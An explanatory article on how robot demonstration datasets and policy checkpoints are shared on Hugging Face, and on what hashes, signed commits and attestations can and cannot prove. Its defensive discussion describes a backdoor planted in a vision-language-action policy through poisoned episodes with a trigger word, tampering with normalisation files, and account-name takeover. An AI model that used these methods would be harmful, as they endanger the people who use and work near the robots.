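# Cryptographic signing and attestation for robot datasets and policy checkpoints

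## How robot demonstrations become a policy, and who handles the files

A robot policy is a trained model that turns a robot's observations, and often a written instruction, into actions. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Many policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, software records the camera images and joint movements, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements from the images. The recordings and the trained policy are both ordinary files, and they often change hands several times between the operator and the robot that runs the policy.

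Cryptographic signing lets the recipient of such a file check that it matches what the holder of a particular key approved. Attestation is the wider practice of signing statements, such as that a certain program produced a file or that a certain camera took a picture. Engineers built most signing and attestation tools for software packages, language models and photographs, and robotics has adopted only some of them. A successful check proves much less about a robot's behaviour than the word "verified" suggests.

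People share many of these files through the hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts datasets and models for download. The hub held more than 58,000 community robot datasets in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026). IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's half-yearly review, says their number grew fifteenfold in a year. Hugging Face also maintains LeRobot, an open-source library for recording data, training policies and running them. The overview page of Hugging Face's *LeRobot* documentation summarizes the process in four steps: teleoperate, record, train, deploy. Merging and conversion often come between these steps, and a different person may carry out each one.

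### Recording and uploading

In a typical setup, the operator moves a small "leader" arm by hand and the robot's "follower" arm copies it. Each recording of a task is a demonstration, called an episode when stored in a dataset. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, the operator types the instruction once on the command line ("Grab the black cube") and then records, by default, 50 episodes of 60 seconds each. The operator can press a key to discard a bad attempt and start it again. When recording ends, the software uploads the dataset to the operator's hub account unless the operator has turned this off. The upload requires a write-access token, a long password-like string that lets a program act for the account.

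Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* describes what arrives on the hub:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| `videos/` | MP4 video, a separate series for each camera |
| `data/` | Parquet tables (a compact table format) with a row per frame: joint state, action, timestamp |
| `meta/info.json` | names and shapes of the recorded quantities, frame rate, where to find the other files |
| `meta/stats.json` | normalisation statistics: mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each quantity |
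| `meta/tasks.jsonl` | the written instructions, each with a number |
| `meta/episodes/` | length, task and position of every episode |

Version 2 stored each episode in its own video and table files, while version 3 packs many episodes into each file. The metadata now marks out each episode as a range of rows and frames, so contributors no longer have a separate file per episode to sign. Changing one line of the task file, which is also metadata, changes the instruction for every frame with that task number without altering the video or joint readings.

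The contributor is the first person who can tamper with the data, and can do so without any hacking skill. The instruction is free text, and nothing ties it to what the arm did. A script could also write episodes that no robot performed, because the library has functions that create a dataset and add frames one at a time.

A thief with the contributor's token can upload under the contributor's name. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites a search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens and notes that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so one token can give a thief access to many models. This evidence concerns machine-learning models in general, but the same accounts also control access to robot datasets.

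The hub operator or an insider can replace any stored file, or serve a chosen target a different version from the one other visitors get. Meiklejohn and colleagues treat this as a possibility and report no case of it. Users who trust an operator must also trust whoever owns it later, and The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* notes that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face.

### Merging and training

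Few contributors record enough data to train a general policy, so someone pools their datasets. The merge command described in Hugging Face's *Using Dataset Tools* requires the datasets to have the same features and joins their episodes in the order given. The same tool can delete episodes, and it overwrites the original dataset unless the user names a new one. On the hub, a merged dataset can look like one person's work. For example, *merged_dataset*, a public dataset published by ccop, shows one contributor and one commit (a recorded change to a repository), so its history doesn't show how many people recorded the episodes.

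Whoever merges the datasets can add, drop or relabel episodes. Even an honest merge produces files whose bytes differ from those the contributors uploaded, and newer tools introduce more such changes. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) introduced a command that re-encodes all the video in a dataset, and another that uses a vision-language model to annotate the episodes with subtasks, plans and corrections. Some of the text used to train a policy may therefore be machine-generated.

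The trainer then runs a script, specifying a dataset and a type of policy. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing policy on new episodes, so anyone relying on the result must also trust the makers of the earlier policy. Trainers can leave data out, add data they do not mention or edit the weights afterwards. An insider can do the same without the laboratory's knowledge. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite ByteDance, which reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of a model unrelated to robots. Since version 0.6.0, LeRobot users can also set a single option to train on machines rented from Hugging Face, so the company that stores the files can also run the computer that trains the policy.

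Training produces a checkpoint, the saved weights together with the files needed to run them. A LeRobot checkpoint typically contains:

- `model.safetensors`, the weights, which are by far the largest part;
- `config.json`, which describes the network and the inputs it expects;
- `train_config.json`, the training settings;
- `policy_preprocessor.json` and `policy_postprocessor.json`, with small state files that hold the numbers these two steps use.

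The last pair is easy to overlook. As Hugging Face's *Introduction to Processors* explains, the preprocessor scales the camera and joint readings into the range the network saw in training and turns the instruction into tokens, the numbered pieces of text a model can read. The postprocessor converts the network's output back into real-world commands. A postprocessor file on the hub, in Hugging Face's *Upload DataProcessorPipeline*, does this for 14 action values using the mean and standard deviation of each. If the network outputs $z$ for a joint whose training data had mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the command is

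$$a = \mu + \sigma z.$$

If $\mu = 10°$, $\sigma = 20°$ and $z = 0.5$, the joint goes to 20°. If someone changes $\sigma$ to 40° in the state file, the same output sends the joint to 30°. A signature over the weights alone would still verify, because the weights have not changed.

### Converting and running

Checkpoints can stop loading when the software around them changes. Older LeRobot policies kept their normalisation statistics inside the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Processors*, the current library stops with an error on loading one of these and prints the migration command to run. The script in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* extracts the statistics from the weights, writes the two processor files, removes the old normalisation layers and can upload the result as a proposed change to the repository. Anyone can run it, including people who had no part in the training.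 It produces a new weights file, so the trainer's signature on the old file is not valid for the new one.

So the converter is another possible attacker or victim. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention attacks on services that people used to make their models safer by converting them out of pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when a program opens the file.

The last step is a command that takes a hub address or a local folder and starts the robot. In Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*, the control loop runs 30 times a second by default. Each cycle reads the sensors, preprocesses the readings, gets an action from the network, postprocesses it, and sends the result to the motors. Someone with access to the robot or its computer can interfere at any of these points. They can swap the local files after someone has checked them, move a camera, or replace the calibration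 file, which the software stores under the robot's name rather than with the checkpoint.

Attackers do not always need physical access. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in LeRobot's option for running the policy on a separate server that sends commands to the arm. Anyone who could reach that server over the network could run their own code on it without a password. Tech Times reported that the flaw affected versions up to 0.5.1 and that the developers planned the fix for 0.6.0, which came out in July. An attacker could have used the flaw to move the arm's joints without altering any dataset or checkpoint on the hub.

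Deployed robots can also produce new training data. One deployment mode records the robot continuously and uploads a new batch every five episodes, and another records a human's corrections for the next round of fine-tuning. Anyone who can tamper with a deployed robot can therefore contribute data to future datasets.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestations

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits regardless of the file's size. A manifest is a list of files with their hashes. One signature on a manifest can cover a whole folder. The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, works roughly this way.

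A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for given data and that anyone with the matching public key can check. This example uses the RSA method with unrealistically small numbers. A file contains the joint readings 12, 40 and 18. Its hash is the remainder when their sum, 70, is divided by 33, which is 4. The signer's private key is 7 and the public key is the pair (3, 33).

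1. To sign, the signer raises the hash to the private key: $4^7 = 16384$, which leaves remainder 16 on division by 33. The signature is 16.
2. To check, the recipient raises the signature to the public key: $16^3 = 4096$, which leaves remainder 4.
3. The recipient also hashes the file received and gets 4. The two agree, so the signature is valid.

If someone changes the last reading from 18 to 19 in transit, the file hashes to 5, the signature still yields 4, and the check fails. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can work out the private key from a number as small as 33. They also need a far better hash, since a file containing 12, 41 and 17 would also pass the check here. Even with these improvements, the check would still pass if the signer had made up the readings.

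A public key is only a number, so the recipient needs a way to learn whose it is. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person, account or organisation. The authority can fail too. Meiklejohn and colleagues recall the 2011 hack of the certificate authority DigiNotar, which led web engineers to build public append-only records of certificates called transparency logs. A log lets the owner of a name notice a false certificate, although it does not prevent one from being issued.

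An attestation is a signed statement about a file, a process or a device. For example, Physlint, a program that looks for defects in robot datasets, has an attestation on its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The page gives the SHA-256 hash of the download (it begins f2a2b1f3), and the attestation, signed by the automated build service GitHub Actions, states that the file with that hash came from the named publisher. A user can learn from this where the package came from, but not whether the program finds the defects it should. The project states that it does not certify any robot or policy as safe.

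### Five questions and an invented example

People who ask whether a policy is "verified" may be asking any of five questions, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a VLA on 500 community episodes, 25 from each of 20 contributors. One contributor has poisoned 5 episodes by adding an odd word to the instruction and replacing the recorded actions with one fixed arm posture, hoping to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the instruction contains that word. The method comes from Bühler and Schutera (2026), who tested it on a real arm in *!Imperio, smolVLA*. All 20 contributors sign their uploads, and the laboratory signs the finished checkpoint.

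1. *Are these the same bytes?* Comparing hashes settles this. The laboratory holds exactly what the contributors uploaded, the 5 poisoned episodes included.

2. *Who signed them?* The signature leads to a key, and a certificate may lead from the key to an account. The poisoner's signature is as valid as the other 19. It also leaves open who recorded the data, since a signer is whoever controls the key, and that might be a thief or someone who merged other people's work.

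3. *How were they made?* On most hubs the answer comes from a model card, a description the publisher writes, and nothing stops the publisher from lying in it. A signed training record would be harder to disown. In the example it would truthfully list all 500 episodes. That would not have kept the poison out, but if the contributor is ever caught, the laboratory can find out which checkpoints to withdraw.

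4. *Did the data come from a real sensor?* A camera that signs its own output could expose made-up or edited frames. It could not vouch for the instruction, which somebody typed. And a patient contributor could steer a real arm into the chosen posture in front of a signing camera, so that every frame was authentic.

5. *How will the policy behave?* Hashes, signatures, training records and signing cameras all concern the past of a file, and this question concerns what a robot will do next. The laboratory has to test the policy or examine its data for signs of poison. Tests with ordinary instructions may well find nothing wrong, because the backdoor stays silent until someone uses the extra word, and only the contributor knows what it is.

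## Content hashes: showing that two copies are the same

A laboratory can compare hashes to check whether it has the same 500 episodes that its contributors uploaded. How much it can trust a match depends on the hash function and who made the files.

In the toy example above, a file with the readings 12, 41 and 17 had the same hash as the original 12, 40 and 18. Cryptographers call such a file a second preimage. A hash function $H$ has second-preimage resistance if nobody can, in practice, take a given file $x$ and find a different file $x'$ with $H(x') = H(x)$. It has collision resistance if nobody can, in practice, choose any two different files that have the same hash. Collision resistance is harder to achieve. Against an ideal hash of $n$ bits, trial and error takes about $2^n$ attempts to find a second preimage but only about $2^{n/2}$ to find a collision, because $k$ files form roughly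 $k^2/2$ pairs and any of those pairs could match. For SHA-256, that means about $2^{256}$ and $2^{128}$ attempts, both far more than is feasible.

An outsider who wants to replace an honest contributor's dataset needs a second preimage, since the honest file is already fixed. A dishonest contributor has more freedom. He can prepare a clean dataset and a poisoned one side by side and adjust both until their hashes agree. He then gives the clean one to a reviewer, who notes the hash, and the poisoned one to everybody else. Only collision resistance rules this out, so it is the property to insist on when anyone may contribute. (Neither property helps if he submits the poisoned dataset to begin with and the reviewer doesn't notice.)

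### One value for thousands of files

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces any number of files to one short value. With eight episodes, each in its own file, it works like this:

1. Hash each file, giving $h_1$ to $h_8$.
2. Join neighbouring hashes and hash each pair, so that $h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2)$, and likewise $h_{34}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The sign $\|$ means "followed by".
3. Do the same with those four values to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and once more to get a single value, the root.

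Suppose a recipient trusts the root and wants only episode 3. She downloads that episode and three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. She hashes the episode to get $h_3$ and checks that

$$H\big(H(h_{12} \| H(h_3 \| h_4)) \,\|\, h_{5678}\big) = \text{root}.$$

She doesn't need to trust whoever sent the three hashes, because false ones would give a different root. Doubling the number of episodes adds only one hash to the download. For 65,536 episodes she would need 16 hashes, or 512 bytes with SHA-256.

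The scheme suits LeRobot's version 2 format, which stores each episode in separate files. Under version 3, a tree built over files would force the recipient to download many other episodes to check one. A publisher could avoid this by extracting each episode's rows and frames, hashing those, and building the tree over the results. Hugging Face's documentation describes episode records that contain lengths, tasks and offsets but no hashes, so the hashes would be an addition to the format. The tree would also have to cover the offsets and the instructions. Otherwise someone could change where an episode begins, or what the robot was supposedly told to do, without altering any video.

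### Hashes on the hub

Datasets and models on the Hugging Face hub are repositories in Git, a version-control system. Git hashes each file, then hashes each folder's list of names and hashes. It then hashes a short record called a commit, which contains the top folder's hash, the previous commit's identifier, an author's name, a date and a message. This last hash is the commit's identifier. It is the root of a hash tree that includes the repository's history, so changing a byte in any file, or in any earlier version, changes the identifier. Anyone can type any name as the author, a gap that signed commits address.

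These identifiers are 40 hexadecimal digits long and come from SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers published a collision in 2017. Git now checks for files built with the known attack, but SHA-1 is still less trustworthy than SHA-256.

Git handles large files poorly, so the hub stores them elsewhere and puts a small pointer file in the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer contains the large file's SHA-256 hash and size. The commit identifier therefore fixes the contents of the pointer file, which in turn fixes the contents of a robot's video.

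The pointers lead to a storage system called Xet, which splits large files into chunks. *XET* (Denis, 2025), a draft specification, describes the method. The software reads the file byte by byte, updating a 64-bit number, and ends a chunk when the first 16 bits of that number are all zero. This happens about once in 65,536 bytes, and every chunk except the last must be between 8 and 128 KiB. Since the number depends only on the most recent bytes, an insertion near the start of a file shifts the later chunks without changing them, and the hub stores only the new chunks. A contributor who adds ten episodes to a large table file may upload only a small fraction of it.

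The 64-bit number only determines where to cut and provides no security. For security, the system hashes each chunk with BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash, and combines the chunk hashes in a tree to get one hash for the file. It uses different keys for chunks and for the tree's inner nodes so that an attacker can't pass off a string of joined hashes as data. Software can fetch part of a file by requesting the chunks it needs. But the content determines where the cuts fall, and they will rarely coincide with the start of an episode, so chunk hashes can't serve as episode hashes.

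### Pinning, and what happens to abandoned names

By default, the download command in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* fetches the latest commit on the `main` branch. A branch is a name that points to a commit, and when someone with write access adds a new commit, the branch moves to it. Two students who run the same command a week apart may therefore train on different data without noticing.

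To pin a dataset, a user requests one commit by its identifier with the `--revision` option. The option also accepts tags, such as `v1.0`, but the same tool can delete and create tags, so the owner, or a thief with the owner's token, can reassign a tag to other data. Only the full commit identifier is tied to the contents. Anyone who pins a dataset also stops receiving corrections automatically and has to decide when to move to a newer commit.

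LeRobot users can easily miss this choice because Hugging Face's example for loading a dataset passes its name but no revision. LeRobot can also train on data streamed from a storage bucket, which has no revision to pin. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* describes buckets as non-versioned and mutable, so a laboratory that trains from one has to make its own list of hashes if it wants to know later what data it used.

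Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Programs usually refer to a model by its account name and model name. If a stranger registers the old account name and creates a model with the old model name, every program that still uses that reference will get the stranger's model.

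If the owner deleted the account without transferring the model, downloads fail for a while, which may alert users. A takeover is harder to spot after a transfer. When an owner moves a model to another account, the hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

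Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial services. Google's Vertex AI offered Hugging Face models for direct deployment and marked them as verified by Google, but some belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, which had limited permissions, and they later removed the code. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

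Their tests involved models but no robots. But the freed name belongs to the account, so the attack would presumably also work on any datasets and policies the account had published. The attacker wouldn't need to hide code in the files, since a policy that moves the arm badly is harmful enough. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that security experts advise pinning models to specific commits and keeping copies in trusted storage. Pinning should work here because the attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the download would stop with an error. The attacker could get past that only by restoring the original files or finding a second preimage.

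### Four edits that honest people make

Even changes that users of robot data consider harmless will change a file's hash. Re-encoding video is the worst case, because every video file gets a different hash even though the new video looks the same to a person and perhaps trains an equally good policy. Hashing the decoded pictures instead of the files helps only if the compression is lossless, and most video compression discards detail. Two programs that decode the same file may also convert its colours slightly differently, which gives the decoded pictures different hashes.

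Reordering the episodes changes an ordinary file hash and the root of a hash tree, although the training program will probably shuffle the data anyway. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a system for checking signed datasets and models as they load into a graphics processor (GPU), deal with this by using a lattice hash. It hashes each example separately and adds the results, discarding whatever exceeds a fixed size:

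$$L(\{M_1, \dots, M_k\}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(M_i) \bmod q.$$

Hashes can be added in any order without changing the total. Suppose $q = 16$, Ana's two episodes hash to 11 and 7, and Ben's single episode hashes to 12. Ana publishes $11 + 7 = 18$, which is 2 modulo 16, and Ben publishes 12. Anyone who merges the two datasets, in any order, should get $2 + 12 = 14$. If the person merging drops Ana's second episode, the total is $11 + 12 = 23$, which is 7 modulo 16 and doesn't match the expected 14.

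This would be very useful for merged robot datasets, whose files match none of the contributors' files. It would work only if the contributors hashed episodes without their position numbers, which merging changes, and the merge didn't re-encode anything. A sum is also easier to attack than an ordinary hash of the same length, because an attacker who can generate many candidate episodes can look for a combination that adds up to the right total. Gan and Ghodsi don't address this attack because they assume that the people providing data are honest.

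In the last edit, a contributor corrects an instruction that says "red cube" where the video shows a black one. In LeRobot's format, this changes the hash of the task file but not the hashes of the videos, so a recipient who kept the old file hashes can tell which file to check. An attacker who swapped one instruction for another would change the same hash, so someone has to read both versions and decide which is right.

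### Estimating how much two datasets share

A file hash can show whether two datasets are identical, but not how similar they are. Two datasets that differ in one episode out of 10,000 have hashes as different as those of two unrelated datasets. *Datasig*, a prototype from the security firm Trail of Bits, produces a fingerprint that lets people estimate how much two datasets overlap without having the data.

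The program uses a technique called MinHash. It hashes every data point, applies 400 different scrambling functions to the hashes, and keeps the smallest value each function produces. For any one function, the chance that two datasets have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard index, which is the number of data points they share divided by the number that appear in either. If 210 of the 400 values match, the estimated overlap is 52.5%. Trail of Bits got this figure when it compared MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with half of itself, where the true overlap was 50%. With 400 values, the firm expects an error of up to about 5 percentage points.

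Nobody appears to have tried Datasig on robot data. If each data point were a whole episode, with its video and instruction but not its number, the two methods would compare as follows for a dataset of 500 episodes:

| Edit | File hashes | Overlap that a fingerprint would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encode all the video with loss | all video files differ | 0% |
| Reorder the episodes | repacked files differ | 100% |
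| Merge with 500 other episodes | repacked files differ | 50% |
| Correct the instruction of one episode | task file differs | 99.6% |

The last row shows why a fingerprint can't replace a hash. With 499 episodes in common out of 501 distinct ones, the chance that all 400 values agree, leaving the fingerprint unchanged, is $(499/501)^{400}$, or about 20%. An attacker who knows the 400 functions could do better than chance by choosing which episode to replace and varying the replacement until the fingerprint stays the same. Datasig is more useful after someone has discovered a poisoned dataset, for finding other datasets that contain much of it.

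### What hashing costs

Hashing large files takes a noticeable amount of time. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupies 8.6 gigabytes in their tests, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, a terabyte takes about 50 minutes. Hugging Face's *Porting Large Datasets to LeRobot Dataset v3.0* puts DROID, a large public robot dataset, at several terabytes, so hashing it once might take a few hours, or less if the computer hashes several files at once. That is tolerable once per download but a nuisance before every training run, which is when Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking, because an insider can alter files already in storage.

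Sentry hashes a model's weights on the GPU instead of the CPU. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at the same time, and combines the results in a tree or a lattice sum. Its fastest arrangement, which used tree hashing, was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Sentry can also hash each layer separately, so someone who fine-tunes a policy without changing its vision layers could show that those layers still match the original. It hashes only the weights, though, so the postprocessor's means and standard deviations would need a separate hash.

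For datasets, Sentry keeps a running lattice sum for each contributor while the training program loads shuffled batches. On the 50,000 small training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, checking took 41% of the data-loading time on the processor and 13% with Sentry, using batches of 32. Raising the number of contributors from 1 to 128 added 15% to the checking time. These results are encouraging for a dataset pooled from many people, but each sum is complete only when the program has loaded all the data, so the policy has already trained on the altered data once by the time a mismatch appears.

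Robot video is also much larger than CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture takes up 3,072 bytes, while a decoded frame at the 1920 by 1080 resolution in LeRobot's recording example takes up 6.2 million. Fifty one-minute episodes at 30 frames per second contain 90,000 frames per camera. Decoded, these take up about 560 gigabytes, roughly 3,600 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, though the compressed files are far smaller. Gan and Ghodsi didn't test video, and a laboratory that only wants to check whether its copy is intact would do better to hash the files as they are.

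### When the hub is the attacker

Hugging Face's command-line tool can check downloaded files against checksums (hashes used in this way) from the hub. The check will detect a damaged download or a file that someone altered on the laboratory's own disk. It can't detect tampering by an intruder who controls the hub, because the intruder can replace both the dataset and its checksums so that they match.

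Requesting a pinned commit doesn't by itself guarantee that the user receives it, because a compromised hub can send something else. To detect this, the user has to recompute the hashes. Git does so when someone clones a repository. The user can then compare the commit identifier with one noted earlier and check the large files against their pointers.

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces", although the company was still assessing whether the incident had affected partner or customer data. Users who had kept hashes from before July could check their own datasets and policies without relying on the company's statement.

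Someone downloading a dataset for the first time has no earlier hash to compare with, so she needs to get one from the publisher by a route the hub doesn't control, such as a printed paper or the laboratory's own website. That works for a handful of datasets but becomes tedious when hundreds of contributors each upload new versions. If contributors sign each commit or a manifest of the whole release, she has to obtain each contributor's public key only once.

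## Signed commits: tying an upload to a key

A commit's identifier depends on every file in the dataset, so a contributor who signs the commit signs the whole dataset. Anyone with the contributor's public key can check the signature without trusting the hub. The hub's "verified" mark is harder to interpret because it also appears on many commits that no contributor seems to have signed.

### What the signature covers

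A commit is a short piece of text. The Git manual prints a signed one with invented names:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `tree` | eebfed94… | hash of the top folder |
| `parent` | 04b87179… | identifier of the previous commit |
| `author` | A U Thor, an email address, 1465981137 | who made the change, and when |
| `committer` | C O Mitter, an email address, 1465981137 | who recorded it in Git, and when |
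| `gpgsig` | several lines of letters and digits | the signature |
| message | "signed commit message body" | free text |

The long number is a time, 15 June 2016, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The first commit in a repository has no parent, and a merge commit has more than one.

To sign a commit, Git writes out this text without the `gpgsig` field and passes it to a signing program, usually GPG (GNU Privacy Guard) or SSH, which many engineers already use to log in to remote computers. The program computes a signature with the contributor's private key, and Git inserts the signature into the commit. A recipient's software removes the signature and checks it against the remaining text. The check fails if anyone has changed the folder hash, the parent, a name, a date or the message.

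The check doesn't show that the names or dates are true. A user can type any name, and by default Git takes the dates from the user's clock. In the manual's example, the key is under a third name, "Eris Discordia", and Git still reports a good signature, though it warns that nothing indicates the signature belongs to the key's supposed owner.

A signature is part of the commit, so adding one to an old commit changes its identifier and those of all later commits. A contributor who signed last year's dataset this way would break every reference that users have pinned. She can instead create a signed tag, a separate record containing the old commit's identifier and her signature.

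### From the commit to the video

The signed text contains no video. It reaches the large video and weights files only through the `tree` hash and the hashes in their pointer files, so someone who wants to check a signed robot dataset has to follow the whole chain:

1. Check the signature on the commit with the contributor's public key.
2. Recompute the hashes of the small files and folders, and compare the result with the `tree` field.
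3. Hash every large file and compare it with its pointer.

Git's `verify-commit` command does only the first step. If an intruder replaces an MP4 file on a laboratory's disk, the commit and the pointer don't change, so the command still reports a good signature. Only the third step detects the replacement. The second step also depends on SHA-1, so a long signing key can't make the chain stronger than that hash.

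A signature on a commit covers the files the commit leaves unchanged as well as the changes. If Ben uploads 500 unsigned videos and Ana then corrects one instruction and signs her commit, her signature fixes the hashes of all 500 videos, though she may never have watched them. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, point out that signed and unsigned commits can alternate on the hub, and conclude that a signature ensures only that the changes are authentic. Their narrower reading is safer for anyone who wants to know what Ana checked, but someone who only wants to detect later tampering can rely on the signature for all the files.

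### The hub's "verified" mark

Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* describes how to sign Git commits made on one's own computer. The contributor creates a GPG key whose email address matches a verified address on her account, uploads the public key in her settings, and adds the `-S` option when committing. The hub then marks the commit "verified". Commits with signatures the hub couldn't check are marked "unverified", and unsigned commits get no label. The company says it offers signing to provide security for its business customers and to give machine-learning benchmarks a cryptographically secure source.

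Most people who record robot data never sign their commits themselves. LeRobot's automatic upload needs an access token but no signing key, yet its commits are still marked "verified". Hugging Face's *Commit History* for a LeRobot dataset with uploads from three accounts lists 49 commits, 48 of them verified. Messages such as "Upload folder using huggingface_hub" suggest that these 48 were uploaded automatically, many through `huggingface_hub`, the company's Python library. The unverified commit has the message "Cleanup files" and comes from an account whose other three commits are verified. The account's owner may have made it with ordinary Git and no key.

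The same pattern appears in smaller datasets. The latest commit in *record-test*, a LeRobot dataset published by ihman, is a library upload with the mark. In Hugging Face's *Commit History* for a small dataset by the user raihanfsti, every commit has the mark, including the "initial commit", which the hub normally makes automatically when someone creates a repository.

The hub most likely signs these commits with its own key. The library used to run Git on the user's computer, but according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0*, it moved to a `create_commit` function, which sends the files to the hub, where the commit is made. Other hosts also sign commits for users. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that GitHub automatically signs commits made through its website, and GitLab's *Signed commits* describes the same practice and tells users where to get the public key.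 Hugging Face's signing instructions don't cover uploads through the library, LeRobot or the website, so for the hub this remains an inference. Anyone could test it by cloning datasets from several unrelated accounts and checking whether the signatures all have the same key ID, which would show that the key is the hub's.

If the inference is right, the mark on a typical robot dataset means that the hub accepted somebody's token. Someone who steals that token can get the mark without a signing key. The commit list shows the same word next to a commit that a contributor signed on their own machine.

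Users can't easily check the hub's marks for themselves either. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's public keys, because Git's own check gave a different result from the mark on the website, and was told that the hub had no such feature. Schorlemmer and colleagues had the same problem. They searched public key servers for the missing keys, found few, and fell back on the website's marks. Anyone who reads only the mark is trusting the hub, which they can avoid by getting a contributor's key from the contributor's own web page.

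Nobody appears to have counted signed commits among robot datasets. The nearest figures come from Schorlemmer and colleagues, who examined 128,338 models, but no datasets, on the hub. Each model had at least five commits, and the data ran to the end of 2023. They found that 20.2% of the signatures were good, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a registry for Java packages where signing is compulsory. A new count would be hard to compare with theirs, because a hub that signs uploads itself can reach nearly 100% even if no contributor owns a key. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly three quarters of all signatures in about 50,000 important software projects on GitHub were made with GitHub's own key. It also found that 95.4% of the people it studied had never signed a commit.

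### Account, key, person and operator

A visitor who sees "verified" beside a username could think it applies to any of four things: the account, which is a login at the hub; the key, which is a secret number usually stored in a file on somebody's computer; the legal person, whom a court could summon; or the operator, who moved the leader arm. For a hobbyist who records alone at home, all four identify the same person, which is probably why people confuse them.

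A commit can be "verified" without a person having made it. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for a documentation repository shows verified commits by HuggingFaceDocBuilder, which appears to be a program, judging by its name and repetitive commit messages. A deployed robot that uploads its own recordings would produce a similar history.

If six students in a laboratory sign with one key on a shared workstation, a valid signature shows that a commit came from someone with access to that key, but it can't identify which student. The author field may name one of them, but any of the six could have typed the name. When one student leaves, the laboratory has to replace the key for everybody. Giving each student a separate key costs nothing and solves most of these problems, although a student can still sign episodes that a visitor recorded.

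A stolen key is worse, because the thief's signatures are just as valid as the owner's. To upload to the owner's repository, the thief also needs write access, which he may well find on the same laptop. Once the owner notices the theft, users have to decide which of her old commits to trust, and the commit dates don't help because the thief can set his clock back. According to GitHub's *Improved verification of historic Git commit signatures* (2022), commits keep their mark when a key expires or its owner retires it, but lose it when the owner reports the key as compromised. Since 2024, GitHub has also kept a permanent record of when it first verified each commit (*Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview*, 2024). That time comes from GitHub's clock, so it could help separate commits from before and after a theft. Hugging Face's signing instructions don't explain what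 happens to old marks when someone removes a key.

An attacker may be able to sign commits as a former contributor without stealing anything. Holtgrave and colleagues found 4,107 unregistered domains among the email addresses in GitHub commits. Anyone who registers one of these domains can receive its mail, verify a former contributor's address as their own, and add a signing key for it. This is the same kind of weakness as the abandoned account names on the hub. University spin-offs that close down could leave many such domains behind.

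The third case is a maintainer who merges a stranger's episodes. For software, when a maintainer merges a signed tag, Git copies the tag into the new commit, which keeps the stranger's signature alongside the maintainer's. LeRobot's merge command works on the dataset rather than its Git history, and it writes new files that the stranger's signature doesn't cover. If the maintainer uploads the result, the mark belongs to her account, even though she didn't move the arm. Users can't treat a mismatch of names as a warning sign either. In Holtgrave and colleagues' sample of 437,211 recent GitHub commits, the author, committer and uploader were the same account in only 30.1% of cases, and the mismatches mostly had innocent causes such as code review and automation.

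Finally, one person can open twenty accounts with twenty email addresses and make a key for each. Every signature will be valid, and every account will have uploaded the data it signed. Signatures from the same key show that the same key-holder made them, but a laboratory needs evidence beyond the signatures to tell whether different keys belong to different people.

### Should contributors have to identify themselves?

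A hub or laboratory could require proof of identity before accepting episodes. The twenty accounts are the best argument for doing so. A limit on how much each contributor may supply is useless if one person can open many accounts, and so is a ban if the person can return the next day under another name. Requiring identification would presumably deter some attackers. It also helps after something goes wrong, because the laboratory can look for everything else the same person contributed and can take them to court.

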